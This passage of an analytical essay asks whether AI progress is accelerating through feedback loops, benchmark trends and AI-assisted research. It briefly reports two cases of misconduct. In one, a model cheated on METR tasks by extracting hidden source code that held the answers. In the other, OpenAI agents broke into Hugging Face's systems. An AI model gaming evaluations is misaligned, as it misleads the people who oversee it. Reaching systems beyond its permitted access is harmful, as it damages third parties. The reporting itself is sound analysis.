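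Anthropic's spending plans show how much the loop relies on future growth. The company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That half comes to over $100 billion a year, more than its run-rate revenue. It did earn $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). The commitments speed up the loop by getting data centres built before customers have paid for them, but if revenue stopped growing for a long time, the company could not cover its bills from sales.

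### Data from use

People who use AI give it new tasks, correct its mistakes and show which answers they prefer. Developers can train on some of this material, and a better model then attracts more use. Developers first need time to collect enough useful data and train a model on it. This delay can be short if fine-tuning is enough, but it is longer if the data must wait for the next full training run.

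Researchers know little about how strong this loop is. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much AI companies spend on data. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, which would make the loop important. They also cite research by Anson Ho and colleagues suggesting that new algorithms mostly get more out of existing data. If so, a shortage of data is less likely to hold AI back, and extra data from users matters less.

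Some gains from data happen only once. A developer can filter poor material out of a training set, but filtering it again adds little. Developers may find it easier to keep supplying data for the later stages of training, especially if AI helps design the exercises that models learn from.

### Rivalry between companies and between states

When one company releases a better model, its competitors risk losing customers. They may respond by spending more on research, releasing models sooner or handing more of the work to AI. Their improved models then put pressure on the first company. Companies can change their prices within days, but producing a competing model takes months.

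OpenAI's recent behaviour fits this pattern. The Straits Times reports that after falling behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, OpenAI released new models, cut prices aggressively and concentrated on agents that automate customers' work. Price cuts can also weaken the money loop, because a developer earns less from each task. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so it needed investors' money to compete this way.

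Governments can take part in the loop too. A government that fears falling behind another country might pay for data centres, approve power plants more quickly or delay safety rules. Governments usually take longer than companies to make these decisions, and construction takes longer still.

Burtsev separates two effects of competition. Competition can increase research effort, which doesn't by itself make progress self-amplifying. It can also change how much developers learn from one another, which does affect amplification. Rivals who keep their methods secret may therefore work harder but benefit less from one another's discoveries.

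### How two weak loops can grow together

Suppose that gains in software and chips each lead to further gains in both. In each round, a gain in one produces a gain 0.6 times as large in the same area and 0.5 times as large in the other. The table starts with a software gain of 100 and shows the gains in each later round.

| Round | Software loop without the chip loop | Software, with both loops | Chips, with both loops | Total, with both loops |
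|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| 2 | 36 | 61 | 60 | 121 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 133.1 |

Without the chip loop, the gains die out after adding up to 250. With both loops, the software gain in round 2 includes 36 from software's own gain of 60 and 25 from the chip gain of 50. Each unit of gain in software or chips produces 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 units in the next round, so the combined gain grows by 10% each round.

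Cunningham and colleagues derive a general test for two loops like these. The pair sustains itself if the product of the two loops' shortfalls is less than the product of the two links between them. Each loop in the example falls 0.4 short of sustaining itself, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The product of the links is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the gains grow. If the link from chips to software were only 0.2, the product of the links would be 0.10, which is less than 0.16, and the gains would die out. Software that greatly improves chip design therefore doesn't create a joint loop unless the better chips also lead to better software.

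Cunningham and colleagues apply the test to two kinds of software research, one that makes training more efficient and one that makes finished models cheaper to run. Cheaper models let a developer use more AI researchers to improve training. For now this link seems weak. In a METR experiment they cite, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

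### Adding the money loop

The 0.6 in the example is close to the strength of the real software loop. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that loop provides about 9% per ECI point, which is about 0.6 of the 15% it needs to sustain itself.

Economic loops also change the condition for accelerating progress. One pays for data and for training larger models, and another pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the combined strength of the software and economic loops is above 1. With the software loop at 0.6, the economic loops need to contribute about 0.4.

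Even a fairly small response from revenue and investment could sustain an acceleration. A 15% increase in training computing power adds about one ECI point, so the money loop could sustain an acceleration by itself if each point led developers to buy 15% more. With help from the software loop, the same formula requires an increase of only about 6% per point, or less if the money also pays for experiments and AI researchers.

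Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the actual response to future work. Revenue growth would be a poor measure of it, since companies also increase revenue by hiring sales staff and finding new uses for existing models. Extra money may also buy less computing power than the calculation assumes. If every developer bids for the same chips, some of the money only raises the price.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with the money loop. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. As in the example with r = 2, the infinity cannot be taken literally. The result suggests that the other loops could matter even if AI automates little work outside software. It is less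 informative about when growth would accelerate, because the simulation begins with fully automated software research.

### When the whole industry amplifies progress

The arithmetic of the two loops also applies to two companies. If each unit of improvement at either company leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at the other, neither company's improvements would amplify themselves in isolation. The industry's would, because each unit leads to 1.1 more in total. Burtsev derives this result for any number of developers. Improvements spread between developers when researchers change jobs, publish their methods or reuse one another's software, and when developers use the same AI tools.

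A regulator could therefore measure every company's internal loop, find all of them below the threshold, and still miss that the industry as a whole is self-amplifying. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration has a related weakness, since it uses a productivity estimate from Anthropic alone. However, the example may overstate the effect of sharing, because passing on a method adds nothing if both companies have already found it.

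Burtsev simulates three invented research environments. In the first, closed laboratories share little. In the second, open developers share a lot but put in a fifth less research effort. In the third, rival blocs put in a fifth more effort than the closed laboratories, share unevenly and need a year to absorb an advance.

| Environment | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
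| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open developers | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The rival blocs reach AGI first, but the open developers have by far the shortest gap between AGI and superintelligence. In this model, then, rivalry leads to earlier milestones and sharing leads to shorter gaps between them. Burtsev chose all the numbers for illustration and varied effort, sharing and delay at the same time, so the simulation cannot show how much any one of them matters in reality.

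### Limits on power and hardware

An AI processor is useless without electricity, memory chips and a data centre to house it. A shortage of any of them can stall the whole system, however much money a developer has. Exame describes computing capacity as a bottleneck that OpenAI has acknowledged.

Burtsev models such a limit by assuming that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply of computing power grows by about 28% a year. In his scenario with weak feedback, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes about 12 years if hardware is no obstacle. If the world has eight times the computing power AGI needs when AGI arrives, supply keeps up. If it has only twice as much, supply takes nearly 16 years to grow enough, which delays superintelligence. If it has three-quarters of what AGI needs, AGI is delayed too.

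This result depends on the assumed growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the supply that takes nearly 16 years to reach in Burtsev's example would take a little over three. The more relevant worry is whether such growth can continue, since Cunningham and colleagues suggest that power, capital or the size of the economy might eventually prevent it.

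Public opposition already affects construction. Local protests stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and developers cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing.

### Leicht's case that fast progress slows itself

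In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that very fast progress creates its own resistance. A homeostatic system counteracts changes, as the human body does when it regulates its temperature. Leicht identifies three ways AI might behave like this.

One effect is organisational strain, which Leicht considers the weakest of the three. A company with a popular product must hire people for reliability, marketing and legal work, and its leaders have less time for research. The faster it grows, the more likely it is to lose the culture that made it inventive. Leicht points out that even Bell Labs, the American research laboratory, did not sustain its best years.

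Customers and researchers also compete for chips. A successful model creates demand, and each chip that serves customers is unavailable for developing the next model. More efficient software helps, but demand can grow faster than efficiency. If agents work twice as long on each task and people give them twice as many tasks, the agents need four times the computing power. Leicht thinks important users, such as armies, will also insist on the best models, which are usually expensive to run.

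The third is public backlash. Leicht compares the mechanisation of weaving, which happened quickly and provoked violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for workers to move to cities and find other jobs. If AI suddenly takes over people's work, he expects politicians to restrict it, because those who refuse will lose votes to those who promise to act.

Some forecasters reply that a government racing a rival power would ignore the backlash and reserve chips for development. Leicht answers that if a model were good enough to justify such a race, the government would also want to use it throughout its army. Otherwise the rival might stop developing, deploy its existing models and gain a temporary advantage. He also doubts that companies could keep their best models secret for long, since investors would want evidence that the technology works before paying for even larger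 data centres.

Leicht shows why resistance might rise with the pace of progress, but not that it would rise enough to hold the pace steady. In the two-loop example, friction that cut each loop's return to itself from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower the growth factor from 1.1 to 1, and the gains would stop growing. If the factor had started at 2, the same friction would have little effect.

Leicht's argument is also weakest against the software loop, which a company can run on its own chips without releasing anything. He doubts that a shortage of good research engineers is what limits AI progress today, so he doesn't expect automated engineers to help much. But he accepts that readers who believe in a software-driven intelligence explosion may not find his model persuasive.

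### Which effects act sooner

How fast gains grow in two linked loops depends heavily on the slower loop. In the example with two loops, gains grow by about 46% a year if every round takes three months. If gains still reach software after three months but take two years to reach chips, long-run growth is only about 9% a year. Adding a slow loop can therefore turn fading gains into growing ones without causing a noticeable explosion.

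The forces that resist AI progress also act with delays, some much longer than others. A company can move chips from research to serving customers almost immediately. It can also stop training within days of a safety incident, as OpenAI did for some of its models in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Organisational problems probably take months to appear. Laws take longer, and new power plants and chip factories take years, so today's computing power depends largely on decisions made years ago.

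Competition for chips is unusual because it slows progress at first and may speed it up later. Serving customers takes chips away from research today, but their payments can buy more chips in a year or two. For a developer that earns more from computing than it spends on it, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, Leicht's second effect is partly a delay in the money loop.

Resistance that arrives late may not hold the pace steady. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a general model of economic growth in which innovation can overshoot. Knowledge builds up until new ideas become very hard to find, then innovation falls sharply and recovers only after the stock of knowledge has shrunk. AI developers are unlikely to lose knowledge this way, so the model doesn't apply directly to AI. But if a backlash took two years to produce a law, that law would respond to the AI of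 two years earlier and might be too weak or too strong when it took effect.

Forethought's scenarios depend on the same question of timing. If the software and chip-design loops are too weak to accelerate progress, it starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots expand chip production, which leaves years for resistance to build. In another scenario, software improves rapidly but stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and chips drive progress later. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in designing and making chips, so the chip loops speed up before the software loop slows.

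## What the trend data show about the pace of progress

If AI is amplifying its own progress, capabilities should grow at an increasing rate. Leicht's account predicts a roughly steady pace instead. Most available measurements suggest progress sped up once, around the start of 2024. It is harder to tell whether it sped up again in 2026, partly because the tests are too easy to measure the newest models well.

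### METR's time horizons

METR has the longest series, which goes back to models from 2019. These are some of its 50% time horizons since GPT-4:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
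| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online summary of METR's work. The others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years. To check whether growth accelerated, METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic chart to the horizons of models released in a given period and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The result depends heavily on when the period starts. The first row below comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and the rest from the January update.

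| Models released | Tasks used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original set | About 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original set | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 set | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the growth rate had never changed, the doubling time would be roughly the same over every period. Leaving out the earlier models makes it much shorter, so growth did accelerate. But this doesn't show that growth is still accelerating. A single drop in the doubling time around 2024 would produce the same pattern, because the longer periods mix slow years with fast ones.

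*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, offers an explanation that does not depend on a feedback loop. Around 2024, AI companies began to use much more reinforcement learning. They started from a low level, so they could expand it far faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The analysis therefore predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would have made models' time horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend.

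### What can change the doubling time

The last two rows of the table cover the same models and differ only in the tasks. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. The new tasks raised that estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. Together, the revised estimates shortened the doubling time by 20 days.

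Estimates for the newest models are also very uncertain, and David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. After GPT-5, the horizon was doubling about once a year if the true figure was 5 hours, or about every six weeks if it was 66.

METR has too few long tasks to make more precise estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January set take people 16 hours or more, and the interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that models had already nearly exhausted the new set.

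In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The January figures in the first table predate this correction and may be up to a fifth too high for recent models. A change of that size matters when comparing two models, but it hardly affects a trend line fitted to many. Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days after the correction, compared with 131 before.

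Cheating can also distort the trend. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs, because counting them as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. Metavert reports that at least 16% of apparent successes on long tasks were illegitimate. If newer models cheat more and METR misses some of it, the trend will look steeper than it is.

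The measured pace of progress also depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, similar to those of older models. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that 80% horizons grew rapidly while companies expanded reinforcement learning, then returned to their earlier, slower trend after OpenAI's o3. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and even more at 95%. METR could therefore still measure reliability with tasks that are too easy for measuring 50% horizons.

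### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, considered whether a second acceleration had begun in early 2026. He found Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate and on it or slightly below at 80%. He expected Mythos Preview, released two months later, to have an 80% horizon of about six hours, which he considered six months of progress in two. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the figure at four hours, which is still about four times the horizon he gives for Opus 4.6.

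Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model, and Anthropic could not keep enlarging its models at that rate. He also considered whether AI had learned general planning skills that would carry over from tasks lasting weeks to ones lasting months. One reader objected that a junior programmer who can complete a task lasting weeks cannot necessarily lead a project lasting years.

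Todd doubted that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the jump, but he couldn't rule it out. Because Mythos Preview is a single model, it changes the estimated trend very little. A feedback loop should produce a series of models that rise further and further above the old trend line.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's data to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. For public models, then, growth on the index sped up once and has since been roughly steady.

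METR's time horizons show much the same pattern. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. Before April 2024, the index rose by about eight points a year, or one doubling every seven or eight months. This is close to the 207-day doubling time in METR's 2025 paper.

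However, the acceleration may be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could have missed an acceleration there.

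Public models may also show only part of the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes unreleased models, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that these models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a problem with any such comparison. A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are, so progress that looks steady on one scale could look like acceleration on another. Stretching the scale smoothly might straighten a gentle upward curve, but it would not remove a sharp bend in 2024.

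### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks how well they carry out cyberattacks without human help. In its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the newest models performed better than expected from the trend since 2024. This is stronger evidence of a further acceleration in 2026 than the ECI provides, but it covers only one field, where Mythos Preview was exceptionally strong. The Institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, close to the figure the ECI implies.

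### How quickly benchmarks wear out

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software. The model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, meaning the information available to it as it works. The difference between the two scores reflects the software, and only the lower one can be fairly compared with other models' scores.

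FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, lasted a little longer. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores don't measure the exact improvement, because the problems changed between them.

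Benchmark scores can rise this quickly even when models improve at a steady rate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 in the ECI formula, a model 15 points below the benchmark's difficulty would score about 5%, and a model 15 points above it would score about 95%. If models improved by a steady 15 points a year, their scores would climb from about 5% to about 95% in two years, rising fastest in the middle. After that, the benchmark could no longer show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

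### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that AI falls short of its benchmarks in practice. He bases this on figures from OpenAI and Google for how often their agents complete real tasks of different lengths. From these, he calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

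Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. In September, he had interpreted OpenAI's earlier data as showing no growth (*Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

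| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. This implies a doubling time of about five months, close to the benchmark trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few for a reliable fit, especially at 80%, which is far above any success rate in the table. But the calculation shows how Naam could find slow growth in data that also show rapid progress, because agents can improve quickly on long tasks that they usually fail while becoming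 only slightly more reliable on short ones.

Success rates also vary by the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Between August and October, they completed 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the average success rate will understate their progress.

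### How much of the gap the tests explain

Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's and Google's researchers know their own projects well. Naam accepts that an expert might finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four. His comparison also uses horizons inferred from the ECI, because METR's tasks were too short to measure the newest models directly.

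The rest of the gap probably reflects how messy real work is. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways METR's tasks are artificially simple. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, and very few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people.

These faults affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR's 2025 paper found that AI performed worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. With a constant 33-fold gap and a doubling time of four months, performance on real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 20 months.

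Naam's strongest evidence is the slow growth at 80% reliability, which a constant lag cannot explain. The data cover only a few months at one company, but they matter because people need that kind of reliability before they can leave AI to work alone.

### New measurements since October 2026

METR responded to such criticism in November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their revision. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks whose results software can check. Exponential improvement alone does not mean that progress is accelerating. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027 is not yet apparent on these tasks.

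The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But two grades a year apart cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

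The revision supports Naam's claim that benchmark performance doesn't carry over fully to real work. OpenAI similarly reported in November that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

METR had already begun to rely on other tests. Before Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) evaluated it on five difficult tasks relevant to AI research. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

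METR has also used the contest to compare what people and AI achieve for the same money, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which they achieve equal improvements. Below that budget, AI is cheaper. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Across the six models METR tested, expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't yet give a doubling time because the horizons start at zero.

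The research firm SemiAnalysis introduced a broader test, GDPx, on 2 November. It covers 11 fields, from chip design to law, and gives agents up to eight hours for each task. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at only 12%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so the results don't measure capability alone. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months, which could eventually show a trend in performance on more realistic work.

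According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining and suggested using it to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on a set of tasks, and it can keep falling after a model has solved every problem in a benchmark. But pretraining comes before most reinforcement learning, so if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration of 2024, this measure might have missed much of it.

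## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Trends in test scores show how fast AI is improving, but not why. According to premise 1, AI itself is part of the cause. To test this, researchers must estimate how fast the same companies would progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Until November 2026, the best evidence came from experiments with programmers and from what AI companies reported about themselves. That month, METR published an assessment of Anthropic after examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

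### From faster tasks to faster progress

People use three quantities to describe how much AI helps with research. Time saved on a task is how much sooner someone finishes it with AI. Output per researcher is how much useful work a person gets done across the whole job. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help in research. Only the progress multiplier bears directly on premise 1, but the other two are much easier to measure.

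Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take ten days, five of them spent coding, now takes five and a half. The researcher works only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

The gain shrinks again before it reaches the company's models. If researchers and experiments contribute equally to research effort, and the company has no extra chips for experiments, multiplying researchers' output by 1.8 multiplies research effort by only about 1.35. Some progress comes from training larger models rather than from better methods. If that accounts for half of progress, only the other half speeds up, and the models improve about 1.2 times as fast as before.

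| Quantity | Gain in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 10 times |
| Output per researcher | 1.8 times |
| Progress multiplier | About 1.2 times |

These numbers apply when researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but faster coding also changes what they attempt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more ideas. If enough of those ideas are useful, output per researcher can rise by more than 1.8 times.

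### Trials with software developers

METR has run two randomised trials to measure how much time AI saves on tasks. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. METR also gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review, so developers may have lost time correcting work that looked finished.

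METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

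Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. But METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit of AI. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

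Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR is therefore considering running shorter, better-paid experiments or setting the tasks itself.

We can't infer much about AI research in late 2026 from the first trial, because it covered a small group of developers using the tools of early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. It is still the best reason to be careful with self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

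### What researchers say about their own output

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, in three differently worded questions, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if it matters little to the project.

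METR thinks even the estimates of value may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

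Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. METR learned that in informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

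METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The fourfold productivity gain that staff reported from Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation, has drawn similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a gain that large very unlikely. It explains that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

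### Eight times as much code

Code output is a less subjective measure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) uses several standard economic models to estimate what the figure implies for research, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. In all of the models, coding agents alone more than double each researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion and says that some of his colleagues disagree.

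The result is above two because researchers use the extra code to do more. Suppose, for simplicity, that coding and all other work contribute equally to research. If researchers produce eight times as much code while their other work stays the same, their output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In the earlier example, the gain was only 1.8 times because the researcher wrote the same amount of code for each project and just finished it sooner.

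But the assumption about quality matters a lot. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the gain in output falls from 2.8 times to 2 times.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness because a model might misjudge how much of the work another model did.

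If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time, and people did the remaining 74% as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people spend time supervising Claude, which lowers the figure, but Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, which raises it, so we can't calculate the actual speed-up from the share alone. The share's rapid rise is more informative than its level, because it suggests that people are handing over whole pieces of research as well as getting help with their own.

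OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours in October. OpenAI has not said how much faster its models improve as a result of the system. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

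Anthropic has published estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Its August risk report said AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanies the model. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, as thezvi notes. METR could check estimates like these against data that outsiders had never seen.

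### METR's assessment of Anthropic

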